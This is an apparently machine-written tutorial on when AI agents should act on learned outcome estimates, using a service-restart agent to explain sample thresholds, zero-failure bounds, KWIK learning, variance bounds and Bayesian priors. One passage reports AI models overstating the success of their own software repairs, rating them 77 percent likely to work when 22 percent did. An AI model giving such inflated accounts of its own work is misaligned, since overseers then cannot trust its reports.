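# When AI agents should trust their own learned estimates of what their actions will do

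## The decision: act on the estimate, learn more, or check first

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out, usually towards a goal that a person has set. Some agents follow rules that a programmer wrote out in full, but many also learn to predict what an action will do, either by trying it or by training on records of others trying it. Such a prediction is an outcome estimate. It may be a probability (a restart fails 2 percent of the time), an average result (a restart takes 40 seconds) or a description of the state that will follow.

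Outcome estimates save an agent from testing every action before every use, which would be slow and expensive. But estimates can be wrong, and some actions do damage that later learning can't repair. Whether an estimate is good enough to act on depends on how many observations it is based on, how much they vary, and what errors would remain even with more data. When the estimate isn't good enough, the agent can try the action to learn more, stick to behavior whose results people already accept, ask someone, or run a check first. Each option has drawbacks, which the designer has to weigh against the harm of a mistake.

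### States, actions and what an agent learns about them

The usual mathematical setting for such problems is the Markov decision process. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. At each step the agent is in one state and takes one action. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and the reward is a number that scores the immediate result. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. A policy is any strategy for choosing actions, and a good policy brings a high total of discounted rewards. The agent can see its current state, but it doesn't know the transition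 probabilities or rewards at the start and has to estimate them.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and that earlier history makes no further difference. The description of the states therefore has to include anything that affects the result.

The agent then learns a separate estimate for each state-action pair, which is one action taken in one kind of situation. *Learning and Using Models* (Hester and Stone, 2011) describes the simplest method. The agent counts how often it took the action in that state and how often each next state followed, then divides each next state's count by the total. It averages the rewards in the same way. The paper's worked example has two states, two actions and 50 experiences, with a reward of +1 for arriving in state 1 and −1 for arriving in state 0. The agent took action 1 from state 0 fourteen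 times and ended up in state 0 again in thirteen of those cases, so it estimates the probability of that outcome at 0.93 and the average reward at −0.86.

In this example, the estimated probabilities for one of the four state-action pairs happen to equal the true ones, while the other three estimates are only roughly right. The exact estimate is based on ten observations, the fewest of the four. Someone who saw only the estimates couldn't tell which one was exact, and someone who also saw the counts would probably trust that one least.

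### Twenty restarts

The running example is a maintenance agent that can restart a web service when the service runs badly. It has restarted the service 20 times without a failure. Now the service is slow again, and the agent must decide whether to restart it without checking anything first.

Operators of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a maintenance agent for the company's cloud platform, can choose whether it checks with a person before acting. Microsoft's documentation page *Run modes* illustrates the two settings with a restart. In review mode, the agent reports that an application is slow because of high memory use, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for a person to approve or deny the restart. In autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in production systems and autonomous mode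 for incidents in test systems. It also advises operators to start in review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then stop requiring approval for the kinds of action that they consistently approve.

That is a sensible way to begin, but weeks are a loose measure of evidence. In two to four weeks, a daily problem yields 14 to 28 cases and a weekly one yields two to four. An approval also shows only that a person agreed with the proposal, not that the restart worked.

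The maintenance agent has four options, which it can also use in sequence. It can restart the service at once. It can run an explicit check, such as reading the current traffic or looking for a job that a restart would interrupt. It can leave the service alone, but then users keep waiting and the service may crash by itself. Or it can ask a person, who may have information missing from the agent's records but takes time to answer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when autonomous agents should hold back, recommends one clear check when an agent is about to act on a guess about the current state. If the check settles the matter, the agent goes on. If not, it hands over to a person.

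The best option depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as on the record of past restarts. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a sixty-day-old shipping address stored with a confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address again is more trouble than an error would be. If it is about to send something valuable, with the same address, age and confidence, it should confirm the address first and decline to ship if it cannot. Similarly, 20 clean restarts might justify restarting an internal dashboard without checking first, but not a payment system.

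### Noise, and doubt that comes from lack of data

If an action has succeeded in all 20 attempts, its estimated failure probability is zero. There are two separate reasons not to take that estimate literally.

Suppose first that restarts of this service really do fail one time in fifty, because two processes occasionally start in the wrong order. Even an agent that knew this rate exactly couldn't predict which restart would fail. This variation in outcomes is called noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however much the agent learns.

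But the agent doesn't know the true failure rate, which might be zero, one in fifty, or one in twenty. Even at one in twenty, a run of 20 clean restarts has a probability of about 36 percent, so the record does little to rule that rate out. This second kind of doubt is about the true average or distribution, and it shrinks as the agent gathers more observations. We call it uncertainty from lack of data, known in the literature as epistemic uncertainty.

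Uncertainty from lack of data and uncertainty from noise have different remedies. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds in classifiers, explains that more observations reduce the uncertainty from lack of data but not the noise. Measuring more features of each case can reduce the noise, but it can also increase the uncertainty from lack of data.

For example, restarting a service may empty its cache, a fast temporary store of recent results. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable systems, warns that some services cannot carry their normal load until the cache has filled again. A restart may therefore go well at three in the morning, when traffic is low, but bring the service down at noon. If the agent describes the state only as "memory use is high", it will treat both restarts as the same state-action pair, and the failures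 at noon will seem random. Adding traffic to the description makes many of these failures predictable. But it also splits the 20 observations between two pairs, with perhaps 18 from the night and two from the day, so the agent has less evidence for each.

So the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model as well as the service. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can sometimes explain what another model treats as irreducible noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and objects that researchers use these two terms for too many different ideas.

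Young (2026) makes this objection precise in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In his construction, every observation comes from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips, but the question is about a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the outcome. Observations from the first region give no information about the second, however many there are, while a single observation from the second settles the question. Similarly, if all 20 restarts took place at night and the danger lies in daytime traffic, 2,000 more restarts at night might reveal almost nothing about that danger.

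### A learner that never finds the cheapest path

A small navigation problem shows what happens when an agent ignores all this. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) uses it to introduce learners that either predict accurately or decline to predict. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each edge along a path is labeled with three numbers, each 0 or 1, which the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is a weighted sum of its three numbers. The weights are [1, 2, 0], so an edge labeled [0, 1, 1] costs 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. The agent doesn't know the weights and learns an edge's cost only by crossing it. It tries to make as few trips as possible on paths other than the lowest-cost one.

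With no data, one simple learner assumes that all edges cost the same and takes the path with the fewest edges, which is the middle one. It crosses four edges marked [1, 1, 1], at a cost of 3 each, and one marked [1, 0, 0], at a cost of 1. It then looks for weights that fit these observations. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit them perfectly and are a natural choice. With these weights the learner estimates the cost of all three paths:

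| Path | Edges | True cost | Estimate from fitted weights | What the first trip determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four [1, 1, 1], two [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 | 12 plus twice the third weight, which is open |
| Middle | four [1, 1, 1], one [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | exactly 13 |
| Bottom | four [1, 1, 1], one [0, 1, 1], one [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | exactly 14 |

(The paper prints the cost of the bottom path as 15 in one place and 14 in another. Its own derivation gives 14.)

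The middle path has the lowest estimated cost, so the learner takes it again on the second trip and on every trip after that. It never discovers that the top path costs 12. Each later trip costs 13, as the learner predicted, so it sees no sign of a mistake and learns nothing beyond what the first trip showed.

The other learner in the example checks which costs its data determine. The first trip shows only that the first weight is 1 and that the second and third sum to 2. The weights [1, 1, 1] and the true weights [1, 2, 0] both fit. The data still determine the cost of the bottom path. Its one unfamiliar edge with a cost is marked [0, 1, 1], which is the difference between the markings [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0], so that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 and the whole path must cost 14. The data do not determine the cost of the top path, because its two edges marked [0, 0, 1] depend on the third weight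 alone, and no combination of the observed edges yields that weight.

The first learner's estimate of 14 for the bottom path therefore follows from the data, but its estimate of 14 for the top path is a by-product of choosing one set of weights among many that fit equally well. The second learner provisionally assumes that the undetermined edges have zero weight, an optimistic assumption that makes the top path worth trying. It takes that path on its second trip and finds that the assumption was correct. It can now work out every weight, so from then on it has good reason to take the path with the lowest total weight, and does.

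A point estimate, a single number such as 14 or a failure rate of zero, does not show how reliable it is. Neither does a close fit to past data, since the fitted weights reproduced every observed cost without error. If the agent also reports how confident it is, that number is itself an estimate and may be poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge whether finished software repairs by the same model would work, on 100 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro gave its repairs an average 77 percent chance of success, but 22 percent succeeded.

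If the first learner trusts its estimate too early, it loses one unit on every trip for as long as it runs, a small loss that it has no way to notice. A maintenance agent can get stuck in the same way by being too cautious. If it wrongly rates a daytime restart as dangerous and always leaves the service alone, it never collects evidence to the contrary. An agent that wrongly rates the restart as safe will discover its mistake when the restart causes an outage.

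An agent can also wait too long to trust its estimates. Strehl and Littman consider a gambler choosing among several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Repeated play improves the estimate for each machine, but an agent that keeps sampling all of them forever never uses what it has learned. The maintenance agent similarly wastes a person's attention if it still asks for approval after thousands of clean restarts under the same conditions.

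In the navigation problem, the second learner needs few trials to balance acting on its estimates with learning more. Li and colleagues show that it takes a path other than the cheapest at most three times, once for each unknown weight, because every such trip teaches it something that its earlier data left open. A trial can still go badly, though. If the two unfamiliar edges had cost 5 each, the second trip would have cost 22 instead of 13. The limit of three also assumes that each edge costs the same on every crossing. The results of restarts vary, so the agent learns little from one trial, and a single failed trial on a payment system at noon may be worse than running every available check beforehand.

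## Counting observations: how many are enough

Because restarts are noisy, the agent has to average over many of them. The designer chooses an error tolerance, ε, which is how far the estimate may be from the truth, and a failure probability, δ, which is how often the error may exceed ε. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result in probability theory, uses ε and δ to give a sample threshold, the number of observations the agent needs before it acts on an estimate as if it were true.

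### The threshold from Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose that a restart fails with an unknown probability p, and that the agent estimates p by the share of failures in n restarts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate misses p by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Requiring this chance to be no larger than δ, and solving for n, gives

n ≥ (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ).

If the estimate should be within 0.1 of the truth, with at most a 5 percent chance of a larger error, the right-hand side is 50 × ln 40, or about 184.4, so the agent needs 185 restarts. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 raises the number to 738, and a tolerance of 0.01 takes 18,445. Extra confidence requires far fewer additional restarts than extra precision, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With the tolerance at 0.1, lowering δ from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the number only from 185 to 265.

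With 20 restarts and δ at 5 percent, the same formula gives a tolerance of 0.30, so the true failure rate could be as high as 30 percent even though the agent estimated it at zero.

The bound holds for any failure rate, but it assumes that outcomes lie in a fixed range. This is true of success and failure if the agent scores them as 0 and 1, but it is true of restart times only if a limit, such as a two-minute timeout, cuts them off. The tolerance is then a fraction of the two-minute range, so 738 restarts are enough to estimate the average time to within six seconds.

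The bound also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the outcomes are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Restarts can be correlated in the same way. If the 20 restarts happened on four nights, five per night, and all restarts on the same night were bound to have the same outcome, the agent has only four independent observations.

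### When nothing has failed yet

Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible failure rate, including 50 percent, where outcomes vary most. A record with no failures allows a tighter limit. If restarts fail independently with probability p, the chance of n clean restarts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets this chance equal to a small number α and solves for p, which gives an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n). With 20 restarts and α = 0.05, the limit is 13.9 percent. If the true failure rate were that high, the agent would have only a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures.

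| Clean restarts, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The first row is the case of the four nights. The other rows show that each tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many restarts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for this calculation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. When a report gives a complication rate of zero among more than 30 patients, they advise doctors to divide 3 by the number of patients.

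The actual failure rate may be far below this limit. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula and cautions against treating the limit as a measurement of that rate. It also notes that the trials must come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

If one of the 20 restarts had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 21.6 percent instead of 13.9. A designer who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and who plans in advance to tolerate one failure, needs 473 restarts, compared with 299 if none may fail.

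These figures also depend on what the agent records as a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long investigators looked for harm before reporting none. If the maintenance agent records a restart as clean once the service responds, it will miss a half-finished job that someone discovers the next morning. Its 20 clean restarts then put an upper bound on how often the service fails to come back up, but they don't measure how often restarts lose jobs.

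### Why ten observations suit a dashboard but not a payment system

Some systems let an agent act without review after a fixed number of successes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) criticizes a common version of this rule, which requires ten clean approvals. After ten successes and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Taneja and Weber, whose company Pheo builds software that controls agents' actions, instead derive the required number from the risk an operator is willing to accept. They calculate that the operator's own stated policy requires 3 to 15 times as much evidence as the flat rule.

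Whether that is too little depends on how much damage a failure does. Suppose a failed restart of an internal dashboard wastes two minutes of someone's time. Even at a failure rate of 25.9 percent, the average loss is about half a minute per restart, which is probably less than the time it takes to ask for approval, so ten observations are plenty. If a failed restart of a payment system loses eight hours of sales, the same failure rate means an average loss of about two hours per restart. Bringing that down to half a minute requires a failure rate of about one in a thousand, and the agent would need nearly 3,000 restarts without a failure to support an estimate that low.

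Few services are restarted that often, and for rarer disasters the number of observations needed soon becomes impractical. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change someone's mind. If an AI model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, a test of 520 prompts is 77 percent as likely to come back clean at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two rates apart. At the same two rates, the figure for 20 clean restarts is 99 percent.

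Kaur's calculation also suggests that running a more discriminating test can be better than adding routine trials. If a test provokes harm in 90 percent of attempts on an unsafe system but only 10 percent on a safe one, a single attempt without harm provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts in the example above. Those percentages are illustrative, and few tests separate the cases so well. But restarting a copy of the payment system under peak load might come close, if the fault the designer is worried about would nearly always appear under those conditions.

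For some actions, there may be no number of observations that is enough. Taneja and Weber sort actions into 33 classes by the kind of consequence, and actions in 13 of these classes always remain subject to review, however clean the record.

The comparison of the dashboard with the payment system treated the upper limit as the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that this kind of caution can backfire. Suppose thousands of past cases show that leaving the slow service alone leads to a crash 10 percent of the time, and suppose a crash does as much harm as a failed restart. An agent that compares upper limits will leave the service alone, because the restart's limit of 13.9 percent is higher than 10 percent. But the restart is probably safer, since it has never failed and its limit is high only because the record is short.

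The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation instead, which starts from a prior, a distribution of what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the record. If every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, 20 clean restarts bring the expected rate to 1/22, or 4.5 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when there is no background knowledge, gives 2.4 percent. The paper notes that such priors can lead to different conclusions and recommends one based on real information. For example, if similar services fail about once in 100 restarts, and the designer gives that experience the weight of 100 restarts, the expected rate falls to 0.8 percent.

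The estimate of 0.8 percent is a better basis for comparing two options than an upper limit, provided that the other services really are similar. If they aren't, the estimate mostly reflects a wrong prior, and 20 restarts are too few to correct it. The upper limit doesn't depend on the prior, so it is useful to check as well before a high-stakes action.

### Many actions and repeated looks

So far the agent has judged one state-action pair, once. A real agent may hold estimates for thousands of pairs. If each has up to a 5 percent chance of being off by more than ε, on average up to 50 in every 1,000 will be, and the agent doesn't know which. Picking the action with the best estimate increases the risk of relying on a bad one, because overly favorable estimates are more likely to be chosen.

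The usual remedy is to divide δ among the pairs. The chance that at least one estimate is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so 1,000 pairs at 0.005 percent each keep the total within 5 percent. This works even if the errors are related. With ε at 0.1, each pair then needs 530 observations instead of 185. For a failure rate below 1 percent, each needs 986 clean trials instead of 299. The threshold per pair rises slowly with the number of pairs, again because of the logarithm, but the agent has to reach it for every pair.

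Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence interval keeps its guarantee only at a sample size chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the designer requires 299 restarts without a failure, but one fails. The agent then continues to 473, the number that would have been enough if the plan had allowed one failure from the start. Either plan alone would wrongly pass, about 5 percent of the time, a service with a true failure rate of 1 percent. Using one after the other raises that to 7.6 percent, because a service that fails the first test can still pass the second.

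An agent that restarts its count after every failure and stops at ten successes in a row will eventually reach its target at any failure rate below 100 percent. At a failure rate of 25.9 percent, this takes about 73 trials on average. If the first failure ends the attempt for good, however, the agent can check the record as often as it likes without increasing its chance of passing.

The agent usually needs bounds that allow for repeated looks at the data. A simple method is to divide δ among the looks, as it is among the pairs. Look number t can use δ/(t(t + 1)), which gives the first look half of δ, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many looks the agent takes.

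Statisticians have found tighter bounds. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a high chance that all of them contain the truth at once. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the practical benefit: an analyst can recalculate the interval continuously and stop at a moment that depends on the data, without losing control of the error rate. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give an explicit formula. For independent outcomes between −1 and 1, the interval after t observations is the average plus or minus

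1.7 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t),

where α is the permitted chance that any interval in the whole series misses the truth. For success and failure, scored 0 and 1, the range is half as wide and so is the interval. With α at 5 percent, the interval narrows to plus or minus 0.1 after about 415 restarts, compared with 185 for an agent that looks only once.

Howard and his colleagues advise using this formula only where simplicity matters. Their better bounds need numerical calculation, and one of them stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval across a very large range of sample sizes. Because width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, an interval twice as wide can still need four times as many restarts to reach the same width. But the agent can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *Physical AI* reports a related method for comparing two robot policies,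 which used up to 32 percent fewer trials at the same reliability because it could stop early.

Looking at the data repeatedly also matters when the agent's designer is searching for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the chance that a session reveals a new kind of failure, and the bound holds no matter when the tester stops. The paper tests it on 4,961 recorded sessions with coding agents. It draws 3,000 sessions at random, repeats this 1,000 times, and compares the bound with the true chance, which can be calculated from the whole collection. For the maintenance agent, such a bound would add information that the failure rate doesn't provide, because a service may fail rarely but in a new way each time, so that the repairs learned from past failures don't help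 with the next one.

### Learners that can decline to predict

An agent can use a sample threshold to decide when to start trusting a single estimate. Li and colleagues introduced the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework with the navigation problem. The framework extends this idea to learners that apply what they learn in one situation to others.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis gives an output for every possible input. In each round the learner receives an input, such as a description of the service before a restart, and either predicts the output or returns "I don't know". If any prediction is off by more than ε, the whole run fails, and the chance of a failed run must be at most δ. After an "I don't know", the learner observes the output, possibly with noise.

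A learner could meet these conditions by never predicting anything, so the framework also limits how many times the learner may return "I don't know". The limit has to hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs, because an agent's own actions affect which situations it meets next, so its inputs don't come from a fixed distribution as they do in much of learning theory. The framework's assumption that one of the hypotheses is true is harder to justify, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) tries to relax it.

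When outcomes are free of noise and there are finitely many hypotheses, the learner can use the enumeration algorithm. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations so far. If they all predict the same outcome for the next input, the learner predicts that outcome. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know", observes the outcome and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses gives that answer at most |H| − 1 times.

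Li and colleagues describe a bar with ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to stop him. The owner wants to predict from the customers present whether there will be a fight. There are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who learned about each group separately might need to see them all. But if the owner assumes that fights follow this pattern, there are only 90 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89 "I don't know" answers.

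For noisy outcomes, the simplest method is the coin-learning algorithm, which estimates the chance that a biased coin lands heads. It returns "I don't know" until it has made (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) observations, which is again Hoeffding's threshold, and then predicts their average. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a maintenance agent that has restarted a service 20 times would need another 165 restarts before it could treat the failure rate as known.

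To learn a whole Markov decision process, the agent runs one coin-learner for each combination of state, action and next state, and divides δ among them. With ten states and three actions, there are 300 combinations, and the threshold rises from 185 trials to 470. Each trial updates the estimates for all ten possible next states, so the agent needs 470 trials for each of the 30 state-action pairs, or 14,100 in total. R-MAX, an exploration algorithm, likewise classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown.

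### What it costs never to guess

A KWIK learner must avoid wrong predictions, which makes learning extremely slow for some problems. Suppose an agent can observe n conditions, and a restart succeeds only if certain ones all hold (a conjunction), but the agent doesn't know which ones. A learner that is allowed to guess can predict failure whenever it is unsure. It is then wrong only when a restart unexpectedly succeeds, and each such success rules out at least one condition it had treated as necessary, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

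A KWIK learner can't use this shortcut. It learns from a failed restart only that some necessary condition was missing, so it may have to observe a great many combinations before it can predict safely. Li and colleagues show that the number of "I don't know" answers can grow exponentially with n. If the agent has to ask a person each time, that person will lose patience long before the agent has learned the rule.

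In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum ask how much a learner gains if it may make a few mistakes. In their clearest example, exactly one combination of yes-or-no conditions gives a positive result. With ten conditions, a KWIK learner may return "I don't know" 1,023 times. A learner allowed one mistake never has to return it, because it can predict a negative result every time until it is wrong, and then it knows which combination is positive.

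For any finite set of hypotheses, their algorithm counts how many of the remaining hypotheses support each prediction. Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. If fewer than 100 hypotheses disagree with the majority, the learner predicts what the majority predicts. If 100 or more disagree, it answers "I don't know". Each such answer eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, so the learner can give at most 100 of them before its first mistake. A mistake means the minority was right, which leaves fewer than 100 hypotheses, and enumeration then needs fewer than 100 further "I don't know" answers. The total is at most about 200, compared with 9,999 for a learner that may never be wrong.

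Adjusting the cutoff along the way further reduces the number of "I don't know" answers, to about √(2|H|), or 141 for 10,000 hypotheses. This is the same problem as the well-known puzzle of using two eggs to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With k permitted mistakes, the basic method needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) "I don't know" answers. Allowing three mistakes lowers that maximum to 40 for 10,000 hypotheses.

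These savings assume outcomes without noise, so that a single observation can eliminate a hypothesis. If restarts sometimes fail by chance, the learner has to collect many observations before it can reject a hypothesis, and the thresholds from Hoeffding's inequality apply again. The general algorithm also has to count every remaining hypothesis, which is impractical for large sets.

The count of mistakes also leaves out how serious each one is. In the example with ten conditions, suppose that the positive result is a crash. The learner that saves 1,023 questions predicts that every restart is safe until one brings the service down. That is worthwhile for a dashboard, but not for a payment system, where the one permitted mistake is the crash that the agent was supposed to prevent.

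Sayedi and colleagues also give a fast algorithm whose mistakes can all be of the less harmful kind, predicting failure when the action would succeed. Suppose an agent can observe 20 possible faults, and a restart fails if any one of several of them is present, but the agent doesn't know which ones. If a fault it knows to be harmful is present, it predicts failure. If all the faults present are known to be harmless, it predicts success. If exactly one fault present might be harmful and the rest are known to be harmless, it returns "I don't know", and the outcome shows whether that fault is harmful. If two or more might be harmful, it predicts failure, and if the restart succeeds, it learns that they are all harmless.

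Each mistake therefore settles at least two faults, and each "I don't know" settles one. So the agent makes at most ten mistakes, and its mistakes and "I don't know" answers together total at most 20. A learner that always had to predict could make 20 mistakes. Every mistake here is a false alarm, a predicted failure that doesn't happen, and the agent learns from one only if someone restarts the service anyway.

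## Using the spread of outcomes as well as their number

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same sample threshold for every action because it has to hold even when outcomes vary as much as possible. Most actions vary less than that. Suppose the maintenance agent can restart the service in two ways. A plain restart nearly always takes 35 to 45 seconds. A restart that also refills the cache can take anywhere from ten seconds to the two-minute timeout, depending on how much data it loads. After 20 restarts of each kind, the agent's estimate of the average time is probably within two seconds for a plain restart, but could easily be 15 seconds off for one that refills the cache.

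### The spread of outcomes and the error of the average

The standard deviation, s, measures how far single outcomes typically lie from their average, and its square is the variance. The standard error, s/√n, measures how far the average of n outcomes typically lies from the true average. If plain restarts have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, 20 of them give a standard error of 0.9 seconds. If restarts that fill a cache have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, 20 of them give a standard error of 8.9 seconds, and the agent needs 2,000 restarts to bring it down to 0.9 seconds.

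*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* illustrates the standard error formula with 36 blood-sugar measurements whose standard deviation is 30 mg/dL. The formula gives 30/√36 = 5 mg/dL. When the study is replicated 10,000 times, the averages have a spread of 5.01 mg/dL.

More data shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same. A rule such as "don't act on an estimate with high variance" is therefore ambiguous. If the designer means the variance of outcomes and sets the limit at a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the agent will still reject the cache-filling restart after 2,000 trials, even though it knows the average to within a second or two.

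There may be good reasons to avoid an action whose outcomes vary widely. If customers lose their orders whenever the service is down for more than a minute, the agent should record how often a restart takes longer than that instead of estimating the average time. This is a question of which outcomes matter, though, and the agent can estimate that frequency reliably even when restart times are erratic.

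For outcomes scored 0 or 1, the average determines the variance. A failure rate of p gives a variance of p(1 − p), so a rate of 1 percent gives about 0.01 and a rate of 50 percent gives 0.25, the largest variance possible for outcomes between 0 and 1. On the two-minute scale for restart times, a variance of 0.01 corresponds to a standard deviation of 12 seconds.

### A margin that depends on the observed variance

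The agent doesn't know the true variance and has to estimate it from the same observations as the average. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that allows for this. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1 with observed variance V, there is at most a chance δ that the true average exceeds the observed one by more than

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

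With δ at 5 percent, the square-root term is about 2.7 standard errors. The other term, which doesn't depend on V, covers the possibility that the outcomes in the sample vary less than the action's outcomes do in general.

The bound is one-sided, which suits a designer who worries only that failures are more frequent than estimated. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), whatever the variance. With δ at 5 percent, the two bounds compare as follows.

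| Observations | Observed variance | Hoeffding margin | Empirical Bernstein margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.035 |

So if the designer wants a margin of at most 0.08, 200 observations are enough to trust the estimate for the steady action, with variance 0.01, but not for the erratic one, with variance 0.25. For erratic actions, the Bernstein margin is wider than Hoeffding's because it also includes an allowance for error in the estimated variance. An agent can compute both margins and use the narrower one, but then it should use half of δ for each.

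Later work has tightened the bound slightly. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that n can replace n − 1 in the last term when there are at least five observations. It also explains that the bound contains ln(2/δ) instead of ln(1/δ) because it combines a statement about the variance with one about the average, and either could be wrong. According to *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024), the larger logarithm makes the interval about 11 percent longer than necessary in large samples, and a modified proof removes the excess.

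### Why a variance rule needs a minimum count

The row for 20 observations is the maintenance agent's record of clean restarts. The observed variance is zero, yet the Bernstein margin is 0.45, much wider than Hoeffding's 0.27. The exact limit for a record without failures, 13.9 percent, is tighter than either. Even when every outcome is identical, the Bernstein margin is narrower than Hoeffding's only with 52 or more observations.

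A small sample gives very little information about spread. Maurer and Pontil also show that the true standard deviation exceeds the observed one by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. For 20 observations and δ at 5 percent, this margin is 0.56. Outcomes between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the bound rules out nothing. Even if all the outcomes are identical, at least 25 are needed before the bound falls below 0.5.

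An agent that judges its estimate only by the standard error would accept it as perfect after two clean restarts, because the observed variance is zero and so the standard error is too. But if one restart in ten fails, the chance of two clean ones in a row is 81 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same fault in the error bars researchers put on language model test scores. The usual error bar is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent outcomes approximately follow a bell curve. On a benchmark with 20 questions, some of these intervals had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 100 percent. In simulations with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true success rate 92.5 percent of the time instead of the intended 95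 percent.

A variance rule therefore also needs a minimum number of observations. One way to set it is to find how many observations bring the Bernstein margin at zero variance within the tolerance. For a tolerance of 0.1 this takes 88 observations, compared with 150 under Hoeffding's inequality. For a tolerance of 0.01 it takes 862, compared with 14,979. Steady outcomes give a larger advantage when the designer asks for more precision, but they give none with only 20 observations.

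### The same record under different priors

Bowyer and his colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples, among other methods. The calculation is short when each outcome is either a success or a failure. A Beta distribution with two positive parameters, a and b, describes which failure rates are plausible. The parameters act like counts of earlier failures (a) and earlier successes (b), and the expected failure rate is a/(a + b). After r failures in n restarts, the agent adds r to a and n − r to b.

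The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Twenty clean restarts turn it into Beta(1, 21), whose mean is the earlier figure of 1/22. Unlike the standard error, this estimate can't be zero, but with only 20 observations the prior still has a large influence on it.

| Prior | Expected failure rate after 20 clean restarts | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 2.4% | 9.0% |
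| Beta(1, 99), similar services failed once in 100 restarts | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Beta(2, 18), similar services failed twice in 20 restarts | 5.0% | 11.6% |

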